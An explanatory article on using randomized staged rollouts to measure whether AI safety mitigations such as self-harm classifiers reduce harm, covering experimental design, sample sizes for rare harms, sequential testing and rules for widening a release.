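# Randomized staged rollouts as evidence that AI safety mitigations work

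## What is a randomized staged rollout, and what question does it answer?

A staged rollout is a release that reaches a growing share of users in steps. Software companies have long released features this way, and AI developers can do the same with safeguards (also called mitigations), which are measures intended to reduce harm from a deployed AI system. If chance alone decides which users get the safeguard first, the rollout is also an experiment. Any other differences between users who have the safeguard and users still waiting for it are then due to chance, so a difference in harm too large for chance to explain is evidence about the safeguard's effect.

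Suppose a company with two million accounts has built a classifier, a small AI model that checks conversations in real time for signs that someone may be planning to harm themselves. When it finds them, the product shows a helpline number and switches the conversation to a more carefully trained model. The company turns the classifier on for a random 1% of accounts, then 10%, then 50%. At each step, it counts the accounts that received a reply that broke its rules on self-harm. This example is hypothetical, but AI companies already use both measures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a self-harm classifier that shows a banner with crisis resources, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

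### Where safeguards act

Some safeguards are trained into the model before anyone uses it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, while safe-completion training, a newer alternative, focuses on whether the answer is safe to give. Other safeguards operate outside the model. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Either can block what it checks. Monitors scan conversations and alert human reviewers. Account enforcement applies to the user, so it carries over to every later conversation. For example, when a user mentions being under 18, Anthropic's classifiers flag the conversation for review, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

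A safeguard is easier to test in isolation when it is separate from the model. A developer can switch a separate classifier on for some accounts and off for others while keeping everything else the same. Refusal training is part of the model, so testing it live means serving two models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares a pair of models built to differ only in their safety training, and then compares two of OpenAI's production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. A rollout that moved users from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking would measure the combined effect of all these differences. Isolating the effect of refusals is even harder for companies that rent a model from another firm. Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that these companies can't control the model's refusals, and that switching providers changes capability,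 style, speed and cost at once.

### Limiting damage and measuring an effect

Engineers stage releases mainly to limit damage. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running reliable services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic. The overall failure rate is then 1%, and the team can withdraw the version before most users meet it.

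*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) distinguishes Uber's staged rollout, which checks whether a feature is making things worse, from a standard A/B test, which checks whether the feature is a success. An A/B test is a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions running at the same time. The distinction matters for safety work because a safeguard that does nothing will pass the staged rollout's check.

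The two purposes also need different group sizes. Mao and Bojinov (2021), in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, describe LinkedIn's standard steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. They treat the steps below 50% as risk mitigation and the 50% step as effect estimation, since an even split gives the best chance of detecting a difference. In the example, the 1% step covers 20,000 accounts, which is enough to notice if the classifier shows the helpline to everybody, but far too few to tell whether the classifier prevents something that happens to three accounts in ten thousand.

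### Staged is not the same as randomized

Many staged releases are not randomized. A company may start with volunteers, paying customers or one country. Each choice limits damage, but none gives a fair comparison. Volunteers may be more experienced or more curious about the product's limits. If 1% of accounts get the classifier because their owners asked for it, a lower rate of harmful replies among them could be due entirely to who asked. Paying customers may use the product mostly for work. One country has its own language, laws and habits, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues warn of the same risk when a company tests a feature in a couple of cities and then releases it in all of them.

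Governments also make the mistake of staging a rollout without randomizing its order. Britain's Sure Start programme for deprived areas reached its communities in six waves between 1999 and 2003. The education department had ruled out a randomized trial because it judged it unacceptable to help some areas and not others. The evaluators, with a budget of £20 million, therefore compared 260 Sure Start communities with 50 that were still waiting, without randomization or baseline measurements. The programme was going to be introduced in waves anyway, and Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, observe that randomizing the order would have answered the ethical objection and removed the bias in which areas came first.

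Randomizing the order takes almost no effort in software. A hash function, which is a fixed formula, can turn each account's identifier into a random-looking number from 0 to 99. Accounts numbered 0 get the classifier at the first step, 0 to 9 at the second and 0 to 49 at the third. Within a step, each person gets the same version on every visit, and nobody loses the classifier as the rollout widens. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) treats this consistency as a basic requirement, along with independence between the many experiments that a large company runs at once.

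### Potential outcomes and the difference in means

Let Y be 1 if an account received at least one reply that broke the self-harm rules in a given week, and 0 if it did not. Each account has two potential outcomes for that week, Y(1) with the classifier on and Y(0) with it off. The effect on that account is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the classifier prevents a harmful outcome, 0 if it doesn't change the outcome, and +1 if it causes a harmful one. No one can observe both outcomes for the same account in the same week, so the individual effect stays unknown.

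The average over all accounts is within reach. Jin and Ba (2021), in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*, give the standard definition of this average treatment effect:

τ = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over the population. We observe Y(1) for a random sample of accounts in the treatment group, which has the classifier, and Y(0) for another random sample in the control group, which keeps the old version. The difference between the two groups' averages, called the difference in means, is the simplest estimate of τ. τ is the experiment's estimand, the exact quantity it is designed to estimate.

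At the 50% step, each group has a million accounts. Suppose 300 control accounts and 210 treatment accounts receive a harmful reply during the week. The difference in means is 210 − 300 = −90 per million accounts, a fall of 30%. These counts would vary from week to week by chance alone. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary, and here it is about √(300 + 210) ≈ 22.6 per million. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −134 to −46. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. This one excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole difference.

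The average effect per account looks tiny because the effect is zero for nearly every account. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1,500 people in a group of a million. In this hypothetical example, one in five of them gets a bad reply without the classifier.

A far smaller test is enough when the events are common. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test of a redesigned assistant at the 5% step of its rollout, with 1,328 users in the control group and 1,346 in the treatment group. The share of responses that transferred users to a human agent at their request was 5.60% in the control group and 3.08% in the treatment group, with a 95% interval for the change of −4.1 to −0.9 percentage points. The share of problems solved without a human was 5.1 points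 higher in the treatment group, but the interval for that change, −2 to +12, includes zero, so the paper rightly does not report the rise as established.

All of these figures describe only the effect of being assigned to a version. As Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, a developer can assign the rules a system follows, but the user and the system then produce the conversation together. In their example, a chatbot is instructed to be rude. A therapist soon persuades it to be civil, while an internet troll trades insults with it. Comparing polite conversations with rude ones would therefore largely compare therapists with trolls. Similarly, the rollout identifies the effect of having the classifier switched on, but not the effect of seeing the helpline banner. The people who see the banner are mostly in distress, so comparing them with everyone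 else would make it look dangerous.

### Why the groups must run at the same time

A staged rollout needs a control group because rates of misbehaviour in live use also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. If a developer gave everyone the classifier on Monday and compared this week with last week, it couldn't separate those changes from the classifier's effect. Google's chapter warns against such before-and-after comparisons because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any live measurement, and even the difference between a working day and a weekend can be larger than the effect. For self-harm, a school exam season or a widely reported death could also change the rate by more than the classifier does.

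OpenAI's figures show why such comparisons are hard to interpret. The company estimates that its safeguards and improved model cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards on self-harm and suicide by 65%, relative to the version of GPT-5 it released on August 15, 2025. It does not describe a concurrent control group, and it cautions that its estimates of how common these conversations are may shift as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. The fall is large, and the company's offline tests also show an improvement, but the live figure alone is not enough to separate the effect of the new model from the effects of whatever else changed over those weeks.

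Even when assignment is random, changes over time can bias the results of a staged rollout. Suppose a useless classifier is applied to 1% of traffic in a week with little misuse, then to 50% in a week with a lot. If an analyst adds the two weeks together, the classifier will appear to increase misuse, because a larger share of the treated traffic than of the untreated traffic comes from the second week.

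| | Accounts with the classifier | Accounts without it | Harmful replies per 10,000 accounts, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week, 1% step | 20,000 | 1,980,000 | 2 |
| Bad week, 50% step | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4 |

The combined rate is 3.96 per 10,000 with the classifier and 2.67 without it. The classifier does nothing, yet it appears to raise harm by almost half because nearly all of its data come from the bad week. This is Simpson's paradox, in which merging groups creates a difference that exists in none of them. Zhao and colleagues avoid it by keeping the control group the same size as the treatment group at every step (1% against 1%, then 5% against 5%) and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. Comparing the groups within each week and then averaging the differences also works.

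### What to randomize

The unit of randomization is what gets randomly assigned to the new or old version. Messages are the most plentiful unit, but they are the worst for most safeguards because every reply in a conversation affects the user's next message, which may go to a different version. Google gives the example of a client that sends two requests in a row. The new version answers the first, and that answer changes the second request, which goes to the old version.

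Assigning whole conversations means that one version handles each conversation from start to finish. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) used this method to compare versions of a software agent, so the same person could get different versions in different conversations. That is acceptable for ratings of coding help but risky for refusals, because a user refused by one version can open a new conversation and try the other. In public chat logs, Kireyev found that refusals in one deployment seemed to make users more likely to continue, and he traced this to people retrying the refused request.

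Developers usually compromise by randomizing accounts, which keeps a person's experience consistent over time, though someone with two accounts can still land in both groups. Business customers often have to be assigned as whole organizations because, as Jin and Ba note, users under one contract must have access to the same features. Developers can also randomize by region or time period. Larger units leave fewer units to randomize, and assigning a thousand colleagues at one firm together provides much less information than assigning a thousand strangers separately.

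The choice also affects the statistics. If accounts are randomized but the analyst counts messages, one person in crisis who sends forty messages is treated as forty independent cases, and the confidence interval is too narrow. Zhao and colleagues checked this by randomly splitting real user data into two groups with no true difference. The test that treated every observation as independent produced too many false positives, while versions that accounted for repeat users kept the false positive rate below 5%.

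### The stepped-wedge trial

Medicine has had a formal version of the randomized rollout since the 1980s. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups of participants switch to a treatment one after another in random order until all have it. The name comes from the Gambia Hepatitis Study, which tested whether vaccinating infants against hepatitis B prevents liver cancer later in life. The country could not introduce the vaccine everywhere at once, so its 17 vaccination teams began one at a time, 10 to 12 weeks apart, in random order. Infants in areas still waiting for the vaccine formed the control group. The design is now common. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2026 review, assesses 85 reports of such trials.

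Mao and Bojinov describe a company's phased release as a stepped-wedge design with two steps, in which no user who has the new version goes back to the old one. The medical literature on stepped-wedge trials therefore applies. Its main warning is that data from treated groups come, on average, from later dates than data from untreated groups. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes "vertical" comparisons, between treated and untreated groups in the same period, from "horizontal" ones, between the same group before and after its switch. Only the vertical comparison rests on randomization. Most published analyses combine the two, so time trends can bias the estimate if the statistical model handles them badly.

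Once every group has switched, no vertical comparison remains. To continue measuring, a developer can keep a holdout, a small control group that stays on the old version after everyone else has switched. The design does not settle whether it is ethical to make anyone wait for a safeguard. Hargreaves and colleagues accept the delay only where there is real doubt about the benefit, or where a phased introduction was unavoidable.

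### What the difference in means takes for granted

Randomization makes the groups comparable at the start. Reading the difference in means as the effect of the safeguard takes three further assumptions.

One assumption is that no user's assignment changes another user's outcome. If this holds, multiplying the average effect by the number of accounts gives the full-deployment effect, which is the difference in total harm between giving everyone the safeguard and giving it to nobody. In the example, that is 180 fewer accounts a week with a harmful reply, out of two million. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. It can arise through people, as when a blocked user borrows a friend's account. It can also arise through the system. Fresh and Shin note that an AI that learns from its conversations can carry effects from one user to the next. *A Common Misassumption in Online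 Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that the assumption fails in most of the experiments that web platforms run every day to compare machine learning models.

The safeguard must also stay the same throughout the rollout. Mao and Bojinov report that developers often break this rule, and for good reason, since the early steps exist to expose faults. One LinkedIn team found at the first step that its new advertising system was underspending the budgets of small campaigns, so it changed the system and continued the rollout. Data from before and after such a change come from two different products. Mao and Bojinov recommend freezing the design before the 50% step and using data from that step to estimate the effect. Likewise, if a classifier's threshold changes between the 10% and 50% steps, the new threshold should be fixed before the 50% step and the effect estimated from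 that step's data.

Finally, the developer must measure harm equally well in both groups. In medical trials, this means not telling assessors which patients received the treatment. None of the 12 stepped-wedge studies that Brown and Lilford reviewed gave enough detail to show that it had done this. In an AI rollout, the assessor is usually a grader, a model or person that labels conversations as harmful or acceptable. A grader that can see the helpline banner in the transcript may be more likely to label the reply below it acceptable. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, even small differences in measurement can noticeably change the reported numbers. In the example, suppose both groups have 300 harmful replies. A grader that missed 30% of them in the treatment group and none in the control group would count 210 against 300, the same result as a classifier that works.

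## How many users does it take to detect a rare harm, and when can a rollout be widened?

The classifier in the hypothetical rollout prevented 90 harmful replies per million accounts in a week, and two groups of a million accounts each were enough to detect that effect. Many of the harms that worry AI developers most are far rarer. The traffic needed to study a harm grows in proportion to its rarity, so developers often have to decide whether to widen a rollout long before they have enough data to know whether the safeguard works.

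### Sample size for two rare rates

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Let n be the number of independent conversations in each group, p₁ the share that are harmful in the control group, and p₂ the share in the treatment group. When both shares are tiny, the standard error of the difference is about √((p₁ + p₂)/n). A test at the 5% level reports an effect when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

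p₁ − p₂ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((p₁ + p₂)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the safeguard halves a harm that occurs at rate p, then p₁ = p and p₂ = p/2, and n = 7.85 × 1.5p / 0.25p², or about 47/p. For a harm that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, each group needs about 4.7 million conversations.

| Rate of harm without the safeguard | To detect a 50% fall | To detect a 30% fall | To detect a 10% fall |
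|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 157,000 | 494,000 | 5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 471,000 | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 15 million | 149 million |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 148 million | 1.5 billion |

(Each figure is the number of independent units in each group, for 80% power.)

To detect that a safeguard halves the rate of a harm, a developer needs about 71 harmful events, 47 in the control group and 24 in the treatment group, however rare the harm is. If the harm is rarer, it only takes more traffic to collect that many events. The size of the effect matters even more than rarity, since detecting a safeguard that removes a tenth of the harm takes about 32 times as much traffic as detecting one that removes half.

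These figures assume traffic is split evenly between treatment and control. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) give the variance of the comparison as proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of traffic in the treatment group, in *SQR*, a guide to how LinkedIn widens its releases. This expression equals 4 at the 50% step and 101 at the 1% step, so a 1% step needs about 25 times as much total traffic for the same precision. In the 1-in-100,000 case, that means roughly 240 million conversations instead of 9.4 million.

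### When nothing happens

A small rollout step will usually record zero cases of a rare harm. The ordinary confidence interval fails here because its standard error is estimated from the observed rate, so a rate of zero gives an interval of zero width. A better upper bound is the true rate p at which n trials without harm would have only a 5% chance of occurring. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

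This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above 1%, but can't rule out lower rates.

If none of the 20,000 accounts in the example's 1% step suffers a particular harm in a week, the upper limit on the weekly rate is 3/20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 accounts. Across all two million accounts, that allows up to 300 cases a week. This limit applies only to the rate with the safeguard on. Showing that the safeguard lowered the rate also requires the control group, and a control group of the same size will probably have no cases either.

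### Repeat users and prolific offenders

The formula uses the number of independent conversations, which is smaller than a live product's total number of conversations because the same people come back. For the same reason, an experiment is more likely to reach significance at 10% of users for one week than at 5% for two weeks, since a second week mostly brings back people who are already in the experiment. When Xu and colleagues asked LinkedIn staff to choose between these two options, most incorrectly chose the two weeks.

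Misuse makes the problem worse because a few accounts can produce most of it. Let K be the number of harmful conversations that an offending account produces. If offending accounts turn up independently, the variance of the total is E[K²]/E[K] times what the simple formula implies. Suppose ten accounts produce 50 harmful conversations. If each produces five, the factor is 5. If nine produce one each and the tenth produces 41, the factor is (9 + 41²)/50, or about 34. Those 50 conversations then carry about as much information as one or two independent ones, and the number of conversations needed per group rises from 4.7 million to about 160 million.

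An analyst can estimate this extra variance from the data using the delete-a-group jackknife, as Zhao and colleagues do. They split the users in each group into ten random parts, recalculate the group's average ten times with a different part left out each time, and derive the variance from how much the ten averages differ. If one account dominates, leaving out its part changes the average a lot, and the interval widens as it should. But the method can only use the accounts in the sample, so the interval will be too narrow if the sample happens to miss a prolific offender.

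Another option is to count accounts with at least one harmful conversation, as the self-harm example did, so that each account contributes at most one event. However, the experiment then no longer measures reductions in the number of harmful conversations per account. If a safeguard cut one account's harmful conversations from 41 to one, the count would not change.

### Ways to need less traffic

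A developer can leave out of the analysis any conversations that the safeguard could not have changed. This matters in ordinary software too. Xu and colleagues report that 60% of LinkedIn's experiments affect fewer than 10% of active users. For a classifier, the relevant conversations are the ones it flags, so the developer has to run it in the control group as well and record what it would have flagged, without acting on it.

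Measuring harm only among flagged conversations reduces the grading a test needs far more than it reduces the traffic. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the classifier flags 1 in 1,000, and the flagged conversations contain 80% of the harm. If the classifier halves total harm, the rate among flagged conversations falls from 0.8% to 0.3%. Detecting that drop takes about 3,400 flagged conversations per group, so someone has to label thousands of conversations instead of millions. Producing those 3,400 still takes 3.4 million conversations per group, about a quarter fewer than the 4.7 million needed when measuring harm across all conversations. The traffic falls because harm drops by more than 60% among flagged conversations, compared with 50% overall, so the test needs about 37 harmful events instead of 71.

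With this approach, if a blocked user rephrases the request and the classifier misses the second attempt, the harm moves into conversations that the analysis leaves out. The analyst must also select conversations by their first flag, before the classifier can change anything. Later flags depend on what the classifier did earlier, so selecting on them would break the randomization.

When grading is the bottleneck, a developer can grade a larger share of the conversations flagged as risky and weight each harmful one found by 1/π, where π is the probability that the conversation was graded. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be very unstable unless the flag catches nearly all the harmful conversations. Suppose a group has five million conversations, of which 50 are harmful, 40 among 5,000 flagged conversations and 10 among the rest. The developer grades all the flagged conversations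 and 1% of the others, so each harmful conversation found among the others counts as 100. The 1% sample will contain, on average, a tenth of a harmful conversation. In about nine experiments out of ten, it contains none and the estimate is 40. In the remaining one, it contains at least one and the estimate is 140 or more.

Researchers use the same idea in laboratory tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe model, which produces harmful ones more often, and reweighting the samples to estimate how often the real model would produce harmful answers. This method has a similar difficulty, because the unsafe model has to fail in the same ways as the real one.

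Measuring a more common precursor of the harm reduces the required group size the most. If conversations in which the model gives some usable detail about a weapon are 100 times as common as conversations that give real help, the required size falls from 4.7 million per group to 47,000. The developer then has to assume that a fall in the precursor means a similar fall in the harm. That assumption may be wrong, for instance if the classifier mostly stops curious people who would never have acted on the information. The smaller rollout can't test the assumption, because doing so would require groups large enough to measure the harm directly.

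### Adding the steps together

Each step has very little data, but adding the steps together can make a useless classifier look harmful, as the two-week example showed earlier. The false result can also easily pass a significance test.

Suppose a million users are active each day and the safeguard does nothing. On the first day, 1% of users have the safeguard and the rate of harm is 10 per 100,000. On the second day, 50% have it and the rate is 20 per 100,000.

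| | Harmful cases with the safeguard | Harmful cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 among 10,000 users | 99 among 990,000 users |
| Day 2 | 100 among 500,000 users | 100 among 500,000 users |
| Both days added together | 101 among 510,000 (19.8 per 100,000) | 199 among 1,490,000 (13.4 per 100,000) |

The safeguard looks 48% worse than the control. The gap is almost three standard errors, so a routine test would give a p-value of about 0.003. Collecting more data under the same schedule would only make the false result look more certain. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, written from experience at Microsoft, lists this as an easy mistake to make in gradual releases.

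As before, comparing the groups within each step fixes this, and here both differences are zero. The weights used to average the differences also matter. The standard error is about 10 per 100,000 on day 1, because the treatment group is so small, and 2.8 on day 2. Weighting the days equally gives a standard error of 5.2, which is worse than using day 2 alone. Weighting each day by its precision gives day 1 about 7% of the weight.

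Pooling can give the wrong answer even if the harm rate stays constant over time. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) describes a simulation with two million users, each of whom joins a group on their first visit. Frequent visitors tend to arrive early, and they respond better to the new version than occasional visitors do. When the new version's share rose from 10% to 50% halfway through, the pooled result favoured the worse version. Holding the share at 10% gave the right answer. Heavy users of a chatbot would also tend to arrive early, and they have more chances to misuse it.

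The blog post recommends a weighted average of the steps as the correction. It also considers using only the last step, which is simpler but can miss frequent users if everyone who arrived earlier stays in their old group and is excluded from the analysis. The hash-based assignment described earlier mostly avoids this problem because the 50% step compares all active accounts, old and new.

### When the safeguard changes between steps

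Pooling also fails when the product changes during the rollout. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes a system that by default analyses each revised version as a separate experiment. Otherwise, the comparison would mix people who have just started using the new version with people who have had weeks to get used to an older one. Even when two experiments differ only in their start dates, merging them changes the estimand to a weighted average of effects at different times.

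Mao and Bojinov estimate how much a release improves when developers change it during the rollout. They use two steps, the largest one that still used the original version and the last one at 50%, which used the final version. At each step, they estimate the version's effect against that step's own control group. The difference between the two estimates is the improvement from the developers' changes. Across seven months of LinkedIn experiments, they estimate that this was an additional 20% improvement in one of the company's main metrics.

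The calculation assumes that a version would have had the same effect in either period. That is plausible for an advertising tool but less so for a safeguard whose targets may be learning to avoid it. A more basic difficulty is that the effect on a rare harm is hard to estimate at all. In the self-harm example, an estimate from two groups of 20,000 accounts has a standard error of about 173 per million, nearly twice the effect of 90 per million. A developer who lowered the classifier's threshold after the 1% step could not tell from these data whether the change had helped.

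Mao and Bojinov allow a release to continue after a change only if the change is minor and adds no new risk. It may be hard to know whether a change to a safeguard meets that condition. For example, a small increase in a blocking threshold looks like a minor configuration change, but it could let through the conversations that the classifier was built to stop.

### Looking at the results every day

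During a rollout, engineers want to check for problems continually, but an ordinary significance test is valid only for a single look scheduled in advance. If the safeguard has no effect and the analyst tests at the 5% level ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Sequential tests require stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the chance of a false alarm across all the looks within the chosen limit.

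The version that Zhao and colleagues use is called the mixture sequential probability ratio test. At each look, it compares how likely the data would be under a range of possible effects, averaged together, with how likely they would be under no effect. If there is no effect, this ratio has an average of 1 at every look, and the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check every hour and stop when the ratio passes 20. The matching 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

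√[ (V(V + W)/W) × (−2 ln 0.05 + ln((V + W)/V)) ]

where V is the variance of the observed difference and W is the variance of the range of effects averaged over. Even with the best choice of W, this is about 3.0 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single look.

In the self-harm example, the interval widens from between −134 and −46 per million to between about −159 and −21, which still excludes zero. Zhao and colleagues give a sample-size approximation, which implies that detecting a halving of a rare harm with 80% power takes about 76/p conversations per group, compared with 47/p for a single look. But the test can stop early, and the average sample at stopping is close to 47/p. They checked the approximation on common outcomes, so it is only a guide for rare harms.

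With few events, it is better to work with the counts directly. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for canary releases, which are small randomized trials of new software, by modeling failures as random arrivals over time. If the groups are the same size and the safeguard has no effect, each new harmful event is equally likely to come from either group. This holds even when the overall rate changes during the day, because both groups share the change.

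If the safeguard halves harm, two-thirds of events will come from the control group and one-third from the treatment group. In a simple version of the test, each control event therefore multiplies the evidence for a halving by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and each treatment event multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The analyst stops when the product passes 20. This takes around 53 events on average if the safeguard does halve the harm. If it prevents the harm entirely, stopping still takes 11 events, all from the control group. At 1 harmful conversation in 100,000, that means about 1.1 million control conversations.

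*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix uses sequential testing to monitor canary releases continuously and stop faulty ones automatically. It can stop them quickly because streaming errors are common.

### Rules for widening the rollout

Engineers use a sequential test to decide when to stop a release, but they need a separate rule for widening it, because the absence of an alarm may only mean that there is too little data. The simplest rule is a timetable, such as moving up a step each day unless an alarm goes off, and Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with this. Under a power-based rule, the developer instead chooses the next group's size so that the test can detect a difference the developer cares about.

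LinkedIn's rule, as Xu and colleagues describe it, scores the risk of the next step by multiplying the relative change in a metric among affected users, the share of users affected, and the share of traffic in the treatment group. A sequential test checks whether the score is below a limit set by the metric's owner. The company accepts a 20% chance of widening a release that is too risky but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one, because it can find and withdraw bad releases quickly. If the test is inconclusive after seven days, the rule recommends widening. Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments and found that the rule would have widened 58% of them from the 5% step after one day. A full week of data would not have changed any of those decisions.

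#### The risk-based ramp

The risk-based ramp that Zhao and colleagues test widens a release as fast as a limit on its total damage allows. Let τ be the safeguard's effect on the rate of harm, N the total number of accounts treated by the end of the next step, C the largest number of extra harmful cases the developer will tolerate, and ε a small probability. Written for harm, the rule is

P(Nτ ≥ C | data) ≤ ε

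The developer starts with a prior belief about τ and updates it with the results so far. This gives a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If ε is 10%, the rule becomes

N ≤ C / (m + 1.28s)

Subtracting the accounts already treated gives the size of the next step, up to a limit of 50% of traffic.

After the self-harm classifier's 1% step, each group has 20,000 accounts and six harmful replies. With little prior information, m is about 0, and s is √(2 × 0.0003/20,000), or 0.000173. If the developer will tolerate 100 extra cases, N can be at most 100/(1.28 × 0.000173), or about 450,000. The next step can treat about 430,000 accounts, or 21.5% of the two million.

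Zhao and colleagues tested the rule by adding an artificial fault to real Uber data. The fault affected an outcome that occurred in about 70% of sessions, raising it by 5% on average. The rule detected the fault after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 hours for a slow timetable. The damage exceeded the limit in 12% of runs, close to the intended 10%.

#### The risk-of-ruin rule

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, give the whole release one budget for damage, which the steps share. Score each account −1 if it receives a harmful reply and 0 if it does not, so that lower totals are worse. The cost of step t, written r_t, is the sum of Y(1) − Y(0) over the accounts treated in that step. R_T is the total cost over all T steps. The developer sets a budget B, which is a negative number, and a risk tolerance δ. The rule requires

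P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ

The chance of using up the budget must be at most δ. To apply this one step at a time, the developer gives each step a tolerance Δ_t, chosen so that 1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T) is at most δ. Each step also has a limit b_t on total cost, which can equal the full budget B or be lower to keep some of it for later steps. The rule then sets the treatment group size, m_t, to the largest value for which the chance that total cost reaches b_t is at most Δ_t.

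Suppose the developer allows 100 extra harmful cases (B = −100), sets δ at 5%, and plans five steps. Equal tolerances make each Δ_t about 1.02%, which corresponds to 2.32 standard deviations. Before the first step there are no data, so the developer needs a prior. Say it expects no difference but is unsure of each group's average by a standard deviation of σ₀ = 0.001, or 10 in 10,000. The variance of a single account's outcome, σ², is about 0.0003. The standard deviation of the first step's cost is then

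√(2σ₀²m₁² + 2σ²m₁)

and it must be no more than 100/2.32, or 43.1. Solving for m₁ gives about 30,300 accounts, or 1.5% of the total. The prior drives this answer. If the developer were ten times as sure, with σ₀ = 0.0001, the same budget would allow a first step of about 290,000 accounts.

After each step, the rule estimates how much of the budget has been used and repeats the calculation. In 5,000 simulated releases with a tolerance of 5%, the true risk of exceeding the budget was about 1.2%. Li and colleagues also found that saving part of the budget for later steps can speed up a release whose early version is harmful and whose later version is good. The rule failed when the new version kept getting worse with each step, because the rule predicts each step from the earlier ones. A safeguard could get worse in this way if attackers gradually learned to get around it.

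### Do these rules suit rare, severe harm?

These rules were designed for losses such as missed trips and lower revenue, which are common and add up. They can break down for rare harms because both the risk-based ramp and the risk-of-ruin rule estimate the variance of outcomes from past data. If a harm affects 1 account in 100,000, two groups of 20,000 will both have no cases about two-thirds of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, s is zero, and the risk-based ramp allows any number of accounts up to its 50% limit. In the risk-of-ruin rule, a treatment group with no cases produces the same false certainty about the new version. Either rule can therefore allow a wider rollout only because there is too little data. A model for counts with an explicit prior on the rate would avoid this, and Li and colleagues provide an extension to other kinds of outcome, but the result would then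 depend mostly on the prior.

LinkedIn's seven-day default has a similar weakness. Tests for rare harm usually end undecided, so the default would widen almost every release. The score also shrinks when few users are affected. Xu and colleagues set a minimum for the affected share because they consider a very bad change too risky even for a small group. For a safeguard meant for people in crisis, the score would depend heavily on that minimum.

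A budget is harder to justify when even one event is intolerable. A company can decide to risk 1,000 lost trips, but it is much less clear what the budget B should be for help with a biological weapon. If B is less than one case, the rule has to keep the expected number of cases in the treatment group below roughly Δ_t, and the company can know that number only from evidence gathered before the rollout.

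Withdrawing a release may not undo the damage either. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that restoring an agent's old configuration does not reverse what it has already done in the outside world. It suggests that trial releases limit more than the share of traffic, for example which tools the agent can use, how many times it can call them and which data it can reach. Limiting traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents. But if an agent can send money, limiting its tools makes the worst outcome less severe, which starting with 1% of traffic does not.

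The rules are based on damage among treated accounts, on the assumption that the new version is the danger. But when a safeguard works, the people still waiting for it bear most of the harm. In the self-harm example, an extra week at the 10% step leaves 1.8 million accounts without the classifier, and about 162 of them receive a harmful reply that it would have prevented. The rules therefore fit best where a safeguard's own side effects, such as blocking harmless requests, are common, because a small step can measure them quickly and fairly precisely.

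### Why a quiet 1% step says almost nothing about catastrophic misuse

Suppose that one account in ten million belongs to someone who, without a safeguard, would obtain serious help with a weapon in a given month. A 1% step of a two-million-account product contains 20,000 accounts, so the chance that it includes even one such person is 0.2%. The chance of a month without incidents is then 99.8% if the safeguard does nothing and 99.9% if it halves the risk, so such a month should barely change anyone's opinion of the safeguard. The evidence is even weaker if graders miss cases or harm comes to light a year later.

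A much larger product would have the same problem. With a billion accounts, the 1% step would contain one such person on average, so there would be a 37% chance of seeing no cases even without a safeguard.

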